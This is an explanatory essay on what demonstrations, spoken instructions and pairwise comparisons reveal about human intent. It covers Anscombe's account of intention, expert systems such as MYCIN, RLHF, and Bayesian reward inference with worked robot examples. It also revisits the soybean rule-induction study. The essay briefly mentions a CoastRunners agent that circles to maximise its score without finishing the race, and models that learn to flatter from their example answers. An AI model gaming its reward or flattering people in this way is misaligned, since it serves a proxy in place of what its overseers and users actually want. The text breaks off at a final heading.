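# What demonstrations convey about human intent that comparisons and instructions miss

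## Showing, telling and ranking as ways to convey what one wants

A person who wants someone else to do a job can demonstrate it, describe it in words, or compare finished pieces of work and say which is better. Parents and foremen have long combined the three. Engineers have also used these methods with computers since the 1970s, at first to build programs that gave specialist advice and more recently to train large language models, the programs behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. The methods differ in what they convey about the person's wishes and what they leave out.

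Suppose a potter who sells bowls by post hires a helper to pack them. The potter could demonstrate the job by packing one parcel while the helper watches. A *demonstration* is a record of someone performing a task or deciding a case, which a learner uses as evidence of what that person wants. The record may be a film, a file or the helper's memory. The helper sees how tightly the potter packs the paper, and sees the potter shake the closed box and listen, a step nobody would have thought to mention. The potter also uses newspaper because the bubble wrap has run out, but the helper cannot tell from watching whether newspaper is part of the method.

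The potter could instead give an *instruction*, a statement in words of what someone wants, which can be anything from a single command to a long document of principles. The potter might say, "Wrap every bowl twice, leave no gaps, never put two bowls in one box." The word "never" covers every parcel the helper will ever pack, which the helper could not establish by watching any number of parcels being packed. But "no gaps" doesn't specify how hard to press, and pressing too hard cracks the bowl.

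The helper could also pack two trial parcels and have the potter pick one. This is a *comparison*, a judgement that one of two or more results is better than the others. The potter can make it in a few seconds, without explaining anything or knowing how to pack. But the helper does not learn why the potter preferred that parcel, or whether a third way of packing would have been better than both.

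### What intent is

All three are ways to convey the potter's *intent*, which is what a person wants an action or a system to achieve, including limits they would insist on but may not mention. The potter wants the bowl to arrive whole, but also wants the packing to cost less than the bowl and to be easy for the customer to open.

A person's instructions and behaviour are evidence of their intent, but are easily confused with it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between AI systems that do what a person instructs, those that do what the person intends, and those that do what the person's behaviour reveals they prefer. Gabriel illustrates the gap between instruction and intent with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and had his wish granted literally. Behaviour can also differ from intent, because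 people sometimes act from habit, haste or ignorance.

A stated wish may also fall short of intent because it can come too early in a person's thinking. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, had 206 undergraduates fill in missing verbs in short stories. When a sentence about Carl and a large charity donation came as the conclusion of some reasoning, 97 per cent chose "decide", "plan" or "intend". When Carl still knew little about charities, 43 per cent did, and the rest preferred verbs like "want". People treat wants as inputs to a decision and intentions as its result, reached by weighing the wants against one another. A potter who says "I want it cheap" has stated one of the wants that go into the decision.

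In everyday English, the verb "intend" mostly applies to a person's own acts. When another group of students in the same work filled the blank in "Enja _____ her husband to pick up their daughter from the airport", 85 per cent chose "wanted" and only 8 per cent chose "intended". AI researchers also use the word for what one person wants another agent to do. Paul Christiano, for example, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is "intent aligned" if it is "trying to do what we want it to do".

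Observers can recognise intent to some extent. In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated a 1997 study by Malle and Knobe twice, with 46 and then 817 participants. Participants agreed closely about how intentional various behaviours were, whether or not they had a definition of intentionality. But it is much easier to judge that an act was intentional than to judge its purpose.

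### The shopping list

The best-known illustration of the difference between directing and recording comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town buying what is on his shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever goes into the basket. The two lists may end up identical, but they differ in what gets corrected when list and basket disagree. If butter is on the list and margarine is in the basket, the shopper has bought the wrong thing and changes what is in the basket, whereas the detective has written the wrong thing and changes his list. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998).

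An instruction tells someone what to do, while a recorded demonstration shows what someone did, including any mistakes. If a potter forgets to tape a box, a film that shows the untaped box is accurate. But a learner that treats the film as an instruction will leave its own boxes untaped, because it takes every slip and makeshift to be intended. To avoid this, the learner has to infer what the potter was trying to do, and more than one intention may fit the same actions.

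Anscombe also described a way to find out what someone intends. On her account, an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and the answers form a chain. Someone might move their arm up and down to pump water, and pump water to refill the house supply. These are all descriptions of the same action. A camera records the arm moving, but the intent is in the later answers. How many of those answers a learner works out matters in practice. A helper who knows only that the potter crumples newspaper is stuck when it runs out, but one who knows that the bowl must not move can use straw.

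Observers can also mistake what people merely put up with for what they aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adapts another of Anscombe's cases, in which a man earns money by pumping water into a house's cistern and carries on after he realises that the water is poisoned. He does not want to harm the people inside, but an observer could not tell him apart from someone who does. The entry also notes that some intentions have no act of their own, such as the intention not to be hit by a car on the way home. A film of an uneventful walk would not show that intention. Most of the limits that people would insist on but do not mention are of this kind, and a demonstrator can respect them perfectly without the learner noticing that they exist.

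### Three things that go by the name of demonstration

Researchers use "demonstration" for different kinds of records. One is a recording of ordinary work, as if the potter hung a camera over the packing bench for a month and forgot about it. The film would show how the potter actually works, including the shortcuts and bad days.

Another kind of demonstration is a performance meant to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), whose newest reference dates from 2016, gives the example of a cook who makes sure a watching novice sees them wash their hands after handling raw chicken. People who know they are teaching behave differently from people who are just getting the job done. Such a performance is partly a message, and in that respect it resembles the shopper's list.

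The last is a file of decided cases. Suppose the potter keeps a folder of damage claims, each with a photograph of the broken parcel and a note of "refunded" or "refused." A hospital's charts with their diagnoses are the same kind of file. Such a file can cover hundreds of situations that no single performance would. But it contains only the situations and the verdicts, not the steps between them, and someone chose which cases to include.

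Studies of intent differ in whether they use recordings of people simply doing a task or demonstrations meant to teach it, and the papers do not always make this difference prominent. Work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers a person's goal from their behaviour, typically assumes that the expert is only doing the task, as Ho and colleagues point out. If a program learned little from a month of film of a potter at work, that would therefore be weak evidence about what the potter could convey in one careful lesson.

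### How machines take in each kind of evidence

An *expert system* is a program that gives advice from stored rules meant to capture a specialist's knowledge, mostly in the form "if these things are true, conclude that". MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe wrote at Stanford University in the early 1970s as a doctoral project, dealt with severe infections such as meningitis. It worked backwards from possible conclusions to the facts about the patient that would support them, identified the likely bacteria and recommended antibiotics, with the dose adjusted to body weight. Its rules came from doctors. At first, researchers had hardly any method for drawing out this knowledge, and they simply sat down with a specialist and started programming. For CADUCEUS, a later system for internal medicine, Harry Pople drew on years of interviews with a single eminent diagnostician, Jack Myers. Expert systems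 thus relied on instructions from experts, and their builders found that experts have great difficulty stating their own rules.

Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with adjustment to data. Some of it relies on a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour, so that a program can search by trial and error for whatever earns the highest total. The rule can be as short as the one in a grid game that Ho and colleagues devised, where a safe square scores 0, a dangerous one −2 and the goal 10. A reward function that a designer writes down is in effect an instruction in numbers, and it has Midas's problem, because following it literally can produce something the designer didn't want. Gabriel gives the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent that had learned to maximise its score went in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race.

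Current language models first learn to predict the next fragment of text in a large body of writing. This makes them fluent but not useful as assistants. One remedy is *supervised fine-tuning*, which is further training on example responses. People write or select good answers to many requests, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar answers more probable. This is learning from demonstrations, and it has the same newspaper problem. If every sample answer happens to open with a compliment, the model learns to give compliments as well as help, because nothing in the examples marks the compliments as accidental.

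Learning from comparisons usually takes two steps. First, people read two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and developers use many thousands of these picks to train a separate program, a *reward model*, to score responses. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a person would be to pick the higher-scoring response. Second, developers use the score as the reward function and train the language model further to produce responses that score well. This two-step method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the picks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) found that efforts to align AI systems relied heavily on human preferences, sometimes on no more than what users clicked.

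A person's choice between options is only evidence of what they want. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the method treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about those things and can stand in for them, but are a poor target in themselves.

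Written principles are long instructions. A developer can include them in the text the model responds to each time someone uses it, or use them to train the model. In one training method, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using a principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten answer becomes an example for fine-tuning. In another, a model judges which of two answers better fits the principle, and its judgment replaces a person's. Both methods turn the principle into examples or comparisons before it changes the model being trained, so telling and showing are less distinct for machines than for people.

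### Skill and goals

Having the skill to reach a result is different from having that result as a goal. Anyone who knows how to pack a bowl so that it survives the post also knows how to pack it so that it breaks. Aristotle wrote in the *Metaphysics* that medicine can produce both disease and health, whereas a hot thing can only heat. He concluded that because a skill like medicine can produce contrary results, something else, "desire or will", must determine which one comes about.

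The distinction matters here because most of the historical evidence about showing and telling concerns skill. The people who built MYCIN asked doctors how to identify and treat an infection, and everyone agreed that the patient should recover. When an expert in such a project could do something but not explain it, the expert was failing to explain a means to a shared end. People may find it easier to explain ends. The potter, for example, could never describe how tight the paper should be but can easily say that the bowl should arrive in one piece.

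Still, there is a case for applying this evidence to goals. The potter can easily say that the pots should arrive in one piece. But the potter may decide parcel by parcel how many breakages to accept for a given saving on packing paper, or what counts as a box that a customer can open, without ever having put these judgments into words. A diagnostician similarly reaches the right answer without being able to give the rule. Some of the experts' rules must also have included goals already. When to start antibiotics before the laboratory has reported depends partly on facts about bacteria, and partly on how many needless treatments a doctor will accept to avoid missing one infection.

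A skill can be tested without relying on the expert's judgment. If we post a hundred bowls packed the helper's way and count the broken ones, we can tell whether the helper has learned to pack, whatever the potter says about the technique. No similar test can settle how many broken bowls are too many. That is for the potter to decide, and the potter's words, actions and choices are the same evidence the helper is trying to interpret. A mistake in copying the skill shows up as broken bowls, but a mistake in copying the goal may go unnoticed for a long time, because a helper who has concluded that the aim is to save paper can become extremely good at it.

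## Measuring how much each kind of evidence says about a goal

A helper who concludes that the potter wants to save paper has picked one of several goals that fit what the potter did. We can use probability theory to measure how well each goal fits, and the same calculation works whether the potter packed a parcel, gave an order or chose between two parcels. The usual model comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which treats whatever a person does or says as a choice from a set of options. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes this model as the standard one for learning from human feedback.

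### Every signal as a choice

The model assumes that the better an option serves a person's goal, the more likely the person is to choose it. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do was worse than standing still. Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a row of shoes by a front door, which somebody must have taken the trouble to line up. In symbols:

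P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The left-hand side is the probability that a person with goal r chooses option c. The goal r is a reward function, so it gives every behaviour a score. The function ψ (psi) translates options into behaviours, because r can score a path across a room but not a sentence. A demonstrated path translates into itself, while a sentence translates into all the paths that obey it, and its score is the average of their scores. The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ the person could have chosen, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

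The last symbol, β (beta), measures how reliably the person chooses. The function exp(x) is the number 2.718 raised to the power x, so when β is 1, an option that scores one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one that scores two points more is 7.4 times as likely. When β is 0, the person picks at random, and when it is very large, they almost always pick the best option. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by supposing that a person's choices fall short of the best available score by some average amount. If we know that amount and assume nothing else about the person, we get this formula, and a larger shortfall gives a smaller β.

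Demonstrations, comparisons and instructions differ in the options a person chooses from. A comparison offers two options, and the person sees both. A demonstration is a choice from every behaviour the person could have performed, and an instruction is a choice from everything they could have said. Nobody writes out these larger sets of options, so the person can search through far more possibilities than anyone could display, but the learner has to guess what they were.

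A learner then uses the formula with Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the observed choice. It starts with a probability for each goal, multiplies it by the chance that a person with that goal would have made that choice, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

### Four ways to carry a cup

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee across a room with a carpet and an open laptop. Path 1 goes straight across. Path 2 goes round the carpet but passes the laptop, path 3 crosses the carpet but avoids the laptop, and path 4 goes round both. The robot considers three goals its owner might have and scores the paths under each.

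| Goal | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Path 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spare the carpet | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Avoid the laptop | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The three goals start out equally likely and β is 1. The owner demonstrates path 4. Someone who wanted speed would do this with probability exp(0) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(1) + exp(0)), which is 1/13.8, or 0.07. For someone who wanted to spare the carpet, or someone who wanted to avoid the laptop, the probability is 7.39/16.78, or 0.44. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the robot assigns 0.08 to speed and 0.46 to each of the other two goals. The demonstration has made speed unlikely, but it doesn't help the robot tell the other two goals apart, because path 4 is equally good for both.

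The robot then shows the owner paths 2 and 3, and the owner prefers path 3. An owner who cared about the laptop would choose path 3 with probability 0.88, one who cared about the carpet with probability 0.12, and one who only wanted speed with probability 0.5. The robot's probabilities become 0.08 for speed, 0.11 for the carpet and 0.81 for the laptop.

Without the demonstration, the same comparison would have left speed at 0.33, because the two paths are equally fast. Jeon and colleagues describe a similar case where a person compares two robot routes that both reach the destination. The answer shows whether the person minds the robot crossing a rug, but not whether they want it to arrive.

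Suppose the owner also says "keep away from the laptop", and could instead have said "take the quickest way" or "keep off the carpet". Paths 3 and 4 both obey the instruction, so its score is the average of theirs, which is 2 for someone who wants to avoid the laptop, 1 for someone who wants to spare the carpet and 0.5 for someone who wants speed. The other two instructions get their scores the same way.

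| Evidence | Speed | Carpet | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Demonstration of path 4 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Path 3 preferred to path 2 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| "Keep away from the laptop" | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Demonstration and comparison | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The instruction is informative partly because of what the owner did not say. Someone worried about the carpet would more likely have mentioned it. Jeon and colleagues use the order "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. A person who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so, and a robot that considers what else the person could have said can infer that they did not want this.

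But the calculation assumes that the owner and the robot use words in the same way. A robot that swapped the meanings of "carpet" and "laptop" would assign 0.63 to the carpet after hearing the instruction. The two would also have to agree on how far "away" is. *Masked IRL* (2025) addresses such vague instructions by using a language model to interpret the instruction and a demonstration together, so that each helps clarify the other.

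### Bits and ceilings

Information theory measures evidence in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and identifying one of three equally likely goals takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) express the information a robot can expect from a question as its uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's goal. The second amount can't be negative, so the expected information can't exceed the first, which is greatest when all N possible answers are equally likely and then equals log₂ N bits. A comparison between two paths can therefore give at most 1 bit, and a choice among the four paths at most 2.

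The subtraction also explains why some unpredictable answers are uninformative. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that asks whether its owner would rather merge into traffic at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The car cannot predict the answer, but the owner can't tell the speeds apart and will answer at random.

Real demonstrations can carry much more information than the cup example. Researchers often treat a demonstration as a series of choices, one at each step, as *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) does. If a robot on a grid can move in eight directions and takes 35 steps, each step can carry up to 3 bits and the whole path up to 105. Picking one goal out of a thousand takes just under 10 bits, so one demonstration could in principle be enough, whereas it would take at least ten comparisons. A comparison shows the robot only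 which option the person prefers, not what they would have done at every step, as Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*.

In practice signals fall well short of their ceilings, and how far depends on β. For the cup, the formula gives these expected amounts of information, in bits, before the owner has given any other evidence:

| Reliability β | Demonstration | Comparison of paths 1 and 4 |
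|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Perfect | 1.25 | 0.92 |

Even a perfect demonstrator cannot supply the full 1.58 bits, because path 4 is among the best for two of the goals. When the owner is unreliable, the comparison gives slightly more information than the demonstration. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found the same reversal in simulated grid worlds in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. An unreliable demonstrator often does something about equally likely under several goals, while a robot that asks for a comparison can choose two options that distinguish between those goals.

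The most informative comparison depends on what the robot already knows. At the start, with β at 1, asking about paths 1 and 4 yields 0.43 bits and asking about paths 2 and 3 yields only 0.32. After the demonstration of path 4, the first question yields 0.15 bits and the second 0.44, because the remaining uncertainty is mostly between carpet and laptop. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, under this model, collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The robot can use a demonstration to choose better questions, while the demonstration is the same whenever the person gives it. The proof doesn't show that demonstrations are worth collecting at all from someone who is bad at giving them, and Ghosal and colleagues warn against always starting with them out of habit.

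The most useful kind of feedback also depends on the task. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) generated six kinds of feedback for ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Descriptions of which situations were good or bad generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. All the feedback came from programs with access to the true scores, so the results don't measure how well feedback from people would have worked.

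### Goals that are not on the list

The three goals in the example leave out an obvious fourth, that the owner cares about both the carpet and the laptop. Such a person would demonstrate path 4. If we add this goal, score each path under it by the sum of its carpet and laptop points, and make all four goals equally likely at first, the same demonstration and comparison give a probability of 0.45 to the laptop alone and 0.45 to both. The robot with the shorter list gave the laptop alone 0.81. Its arithmetic was correct, but nothing in the result would have shown that a plausible goal was missing from its list.

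Researchers usually avoid this problem by giving each aspect of the task a weight, so that any mixture of speed, carpet and laptop is a possible goal. But no mixture of those three amounts to keeping the cup upright. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability a goal already has, so a goal that is not on the list starts at 0 and stays there, even after a thousand demonstrations by an owner who never spills a drop.

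Saying it aloud would not help either. If the owner says "keep the cup upright" in place of the three earlier sentences, the robot looks for paths that obey. It can take any of the four with the cup upright, so the sentence has an average score of 1 under every listed goal. The robot would end up with 0.34 for speed and 0.33 for each of the others, almost the same values it started with. A human helper would realise that the potter, or the coffee drinker, wanted something the helper had not thought of. For a robot to do that, its designers have to build in a way to add goals to the list.

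When the owner's real goal is missing from the robot's list, the robot counts the demonstration as evidence for the goals that are on it. The owner may have taken path 4 because the edge of the carpet and the laptop's cable would both have jolted the cup. The robot instead takes the choice as evidence that the owner wants to avoid the carpet and the laptop, so in a room with neither, nothing it has learned would stop it from tilting the cup and spilling the coffee.

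In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to detect when a robot's list of possible goals is incomplete. Their robot estimates β together with the goal instead of fixing β in advance. If the person seems to be acting almost at random under every goal on the list, the more likely explanation is that the list is incomplete. For example, a person might keep pushing the robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, when the list includes nothing about height.

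This works only when the missing goal produces behaviour that the listed goals explain badly. The owner who always takes path 4 to protect the coffee looks like someone very reliably protecting carpets or laptops, so the method doesn't detect that a goal is missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to get worse as lists grow, because a longer list is more likely to contain a goal that fits by accident. They propose collecting much more input from the person, varied enough that eventually no listed goal can explain all of it.

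### Where the model misjudges people

Even with the right goal on the list, the robot can be wrong about what else the person could have done. Suppose a chair blocks the way round the carpet, so that only paths 1 and 3 are open, and the owner takes path 3. A robot that accounts for the chair assigns a probability of 0.30 to the goal of sparing the carpet, but a robot that misses the chair assigns 0.09, because it treats the owner as having turned down two chances to spare the carpet.

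Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because they never noticed the cheap one next to it, and a robot concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. The researchers then simulated people crossing four grids containing lava, and measured how many points a robot lost by acting on a wrong idea of the person's options. In half or more of the cases, it lost nothing. When the robot's list of options included everything the person could do, plus something better that they couldn't, the robot lost 0.23 points on average.

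The average loss rose to 2.06, and the worst to 24.7, when the person also had options missing from the robot's list. In one such case, both routes open to the person were bad, and they took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list included that route but not the worse one, and every other route on it was better. So the robot inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options, since that makes such cases rarer.

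The robot also needs a value for β, which researchers often set to a fixed number, such as 1. If the robot assumes that its owner is very reliable, with a β of 5, a single demonstration of path 4 cuts the probability that the owner wants speed to about 1 in 22,000. If the owner did want speed and was merely distracted, the robot would need a lot more evidence to correct its estimate. Ghosal and colleagues showed that assuming too high a β does much more harm than assuming too low a one, because the robot becomes confident in conclusions drawn from people's mistakes, and they recommend guessing low when in doubt.

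Measuring β is better still. Ghosal and colleagues estimated it by giving people known goals to pursue, then used the estimate to interpret feedback about unknown goals. In a study with seven people, where slippery controls made demonstrations hard to give, this improved what the robot learned from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample was very small, and the method assumes that people are as reliable when pursuing an assigned goal as when pursuing their own. In simulations, fitting β helped when the simulated people were short-sighted but not when they were too optimistic about their luck, so a single β can't account for every human failing.

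In the model, the goal is also the only thing that draws a person towards one option. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds a bias towards whatever the person expects or notices first, which affects the choice even if they barely think about it. If the robot shows path 3 first, and the owner favours the first path shown as strongly as if it were worth two extra points, their preference for path 3 over path 2 is much weaker evidence and gives the laptop 0.42 instead of 0.59. If the owner pays no attention to the merits of the paths, their answer carries no information about the goal, however firmly they give it.

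People can also attend to one part of their goal and neglect another. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee, carefully avoiding a laptop but paying little attention to how close the cup comes to a bystander. With a single β for the whole demonstration, the robot would treat both distances as equally deliberate. Merker and colleagues instead give each aspect its own reliability. Their robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it seemed to learn about the bystander, and asks the demonstrator to compare paths that differ in their distance from the bystander. In a user study, choosing questions this way helped the robot recover people's goals. Telling people which aspect to look at before they answered also helped.

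## Knowledge that experts can show but not state

A robot can learn from "keep away from the laptop" only if its owner can put the wish into words. People who are good at a job often can't do that for much of what they know, and a common argument for showing over telling starts from this. It has three premises:

1. People apply distinctions that they cannot state.
2. Those distinctions affect what they do.
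3. A learner can recover the distinctions from a record of what they did.

A demonstration conveys something that an instruction leaves out when the expert can't state the rule, the recording includes situations where the rule matters, and the learner infers the right rule from it. Any of these conditions can fail. An expert who seems unable to state a rule may only have needed a better question. A distinction may matter only in situations that never came up during recording. A learner may find a different rule that fits the record equally well.

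### Polanyi's claim

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge a person can use but cannot fully put into words. The name comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick a familiar face out of a thousand but usually can't say how we do it. Polanyi argued that we rely on the features of the face while attending to the whole. A description would have to list those features, which we are not attending to.

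Polanyi considered an objection to this. A police witness who can't describe a suspect's face can still pick out matching noses and mouths from a collection of pictures, and the police can assemble a fair likeness from them. So perhaps the witness could tell us what the face looks like, given the right means. Polanyi replied that the witness knew the face before seeing the pictures, and still can't say how they match a remembered nose to a pictured one. The witness conveys the face by choosing between options, so a comparison can sometimes bring out what a description cannot.

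Polanyi's earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), discusses skills such as cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the side they are falling to. For a given lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it does not help anyone to ride. Polanyi added that an apprentice who watches a master can pick up rules that the master does not know. This is the argument for demonstrations, but Polanyi meant it as a description of how crafts survive and had no experiment to support it.

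### Know-how, say-how and show-how

The people who built expert systems ran into the same difficulty in practice. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Edward Feigenbaum (1977) described the work of the "knowledge engineer", who turns a specialist's knowledge into a program, and listed acquiring that knowledge among the field's important technical problems. Donald Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, quoted Feigenbaum as calling it "the bottleneck problem of applied artificial intelligence". Michie also remarked that after almost ten years of this work, no more than about ten expert systems were earning money.

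In the usual method, as Michie described it, an interviewer tries to get the expert to turn know-how into "say-how", meaning explicit rules. Programmers then convert the rules into code, and the running program produces "show-how", or skilled behaviour. The plan had seemed reasonable because experts were confident that they could supply the rules.

Michie's laboratory tested whether the gap between what experts can do and what they can explain is the same for every task. He reported that the gap grows with the complexity of the skill, and that as complexity increased, parts of the skill became inaccessible even to the expert "surprisingly soon". He called the results conclusive but gave no figures.

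Michie gave the example of a chess ending with king and rook against king and knight. A master needs only a few seconds to see whether the side with the knight is lost in two half-moves, meaning that whatever it plays, the other side can take the knight or give checkmate at once. Looking one half-move further ahead takes a master up to half a minute, and masters occasionally make mistakes. Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist, was both expert and programmer for this harder problem, and he needed months to write a good program. This fits Michie's claim, but it is one person's experience with one chess ending.

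Michie based his way around the bottleneck on watching how experts train people. Employers hire experts both to do the work and to teach it, and experts teach mostly through a carefully ordered series of examples, though they may leave a lot out. A machine that could learn from such examples would not need the expert to state the rules.

In this technique, called *rule induction*, a program receives decided cases, each a list of attributes and a verdict, and works out rules that reproduce the verdicts. Michie's laboratory used extensions of Quinlan's program ID3, which builds a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a verdict. At each step, ID3 chooses the question that most reduces uncertainty about the verdict.

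Suppose the potter's folder holds eight damage claims, four refunded and four refused, so the uncertainty about a verdict is one bit. The potter refunded three of the four claims with a crushed box and one of the four with an intact box, so knowing the state of the box leaves 0.81 bits. The potter also refunded four of the five claims that arrived within a week and none of the three that came later, so knowing whether a claim arrived within a week leaves 0.45 bits. ID3 would therefore split the claims by date first and repeat the calculation within each group. The potter may never have mentioned, or noticed, that late claims always fail.

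In Michie's scheme, the program displays its rules and the expert still checks whether they make sense. An expert who dislikes a rule can edit it, but more often supplies new examples and lets the program try again. So people can object to a rule that they could not have written themselves.

### The soybean experiment

Supporters of rule induction repeatedly cited as evidence a University of Illinois study of soybean diseases. Michalski and Chilausky (1999, a reprint of their 1980 paper) describe it as a comparison between writing down experts' knowledge directly and inducing rules from examples.

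In Michie's account, the researchers chose 19 common diseases and described each plant by 35 attributes, such as the time of year, the rainfall and whether the leaf spots had yellow halos. They gave the induction program 307 cases with confirmed diagnoses. They also worked with Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist specialising in soybean diseases, to write down rules in the conventional way.

The rules that came from experts were fairly elaborate. Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, print several from a later version of the system. The rule for powdery mildew has three main signs, which count for 80 per cent of the score: the disease appears in August or September, the leaves look abnormal, and mildew grows on their upper surface. Two supporting signs, low rainfall and a temperature that is at least normal,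 count for the other 20 per cent.

For example, a plant might fall ill in August after normal rainfall, at a normal temperature, with mildew on top of its leaves. It has all the main signs of powdery mildew and half of the supporting ones, so that disease scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. Downy mildew, a similar disease, scores 0.79 under its own rule, so the system ranks it second, as an alternative. If the mildew were on the underside of the leaves, downy mildew would score 0.9 and powdery mildew would fall below the cut-off of 0.65.

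Michie writes that when the researchers tested both sets of rules on 376 new cases, the rules from the interviews were right 83 per cent of the time. The induced rules were right more than 99 per cent of the time, with one plant misclassified. Jacobsen worked hard to improve his own rules and got them to 93 per cent. He then gave them up and adopted the machine's rules as his reference, and he was still using them when Michie wrote.

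Michie took the story as proof that experts know more than they can say, but Jacobsen's revision also counts against a strong version of that claim. His first rules got about 64 plants wrong, and his revised rules got about 26 wrong. When he tried again with the computer's help, he could evidently state much of what his first rules had left out.

The published figures do not agree with one another. Michie took his from Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen (1976), in *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning*, a conference paper with the expert himself among its authors. The 1983 report gives others, for 340 cases:

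| Rules | Michie, 376 cases | 1983 report, first choice correct | 1983 report, correct disease among those suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| From experts | 83% | 71.8% | 96.9% |
| Jacobsen's revision | 93% | – | – |
| Induced | over 99% | 97.6% | 100% |

The number of cases explains only part of this. According to the notes to *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the version of the data that other researchers have used, earlier work left out four of the 19 diseases because they had so few examples. A 1988 study that used the data had 340 test cases, as did the 1983 report. An edition that combines the training and test cases, credited to Michalski and Chilausky (1988), holds 683, which matches Michie's 307 training cases plus his 376 test cases. So his larger test set probably included 36 cases of the rare diseases. But even if both sets of rules had got all 36 right, the 1983 scores would rise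 only to about 74 and 98 per cent, so the rules or the scoring must have differed too. The 1983 report lists 17 diseases and 41 attributes, so the system had changed by then.

All versions put the induced rules ahead, but the size of the lead depends on what counts as correct. In 1983 the experts' rules ranked the right disease first in only 71.8 per cent of cases but included it among their suggestions in 96.9 per cent. Neither set of rules was very decisive. The experts' rules averaged 2.9 suggestions per case and the induced rules 2.64. The pathologists could evidently say which signs went with which disease, but their rules did worse at choosing between diseases that looked alike.

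That weakness may not have been the experts' fault. The researchers had assumed the 80 and 20 per cent weights for main and supporting signs, and their scoring method weighted the signs within each group equally. A pathologist who thinks that mildew on the upper surface is almost conclusive could not express this in such a rule. If asked for better weights, the experts might have been able to supply them. Only if they could not would this be evidence of tacit knowledge.

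Some of the experts' rules may also have contained plain mistakes. Marion Edwards, who tried to reproduce the results in 1990 and 1991, found two suspicious rules, described in *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992). The rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall, although all ten cases in the public data had above-normal rainfall. For a leaf disease, the expert's rule required normal or higher rainfall and the induced rule required normal or lower, and the two available data sets supported different rules. If someone wrote "less" for "more" while taking down a rule, the expert's score would fall for a reason unrelated to how well he could put his knowledge into words.

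The data also had faults. In 144 cases they described the plant as having a normal stem but also as having fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". Edwards could not reproduce the original results even for simple rules, and suspected that the public data were not the data used in the original study. Under Edwards's own method, correcting the contradictions raised the overall score of the experts' rules only from 82.9 to 83.0 per cent. The faults therefore don't overturn the finding that induction did well, but they make its exact margin over the expert doubtful.

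### What the experts still had to say

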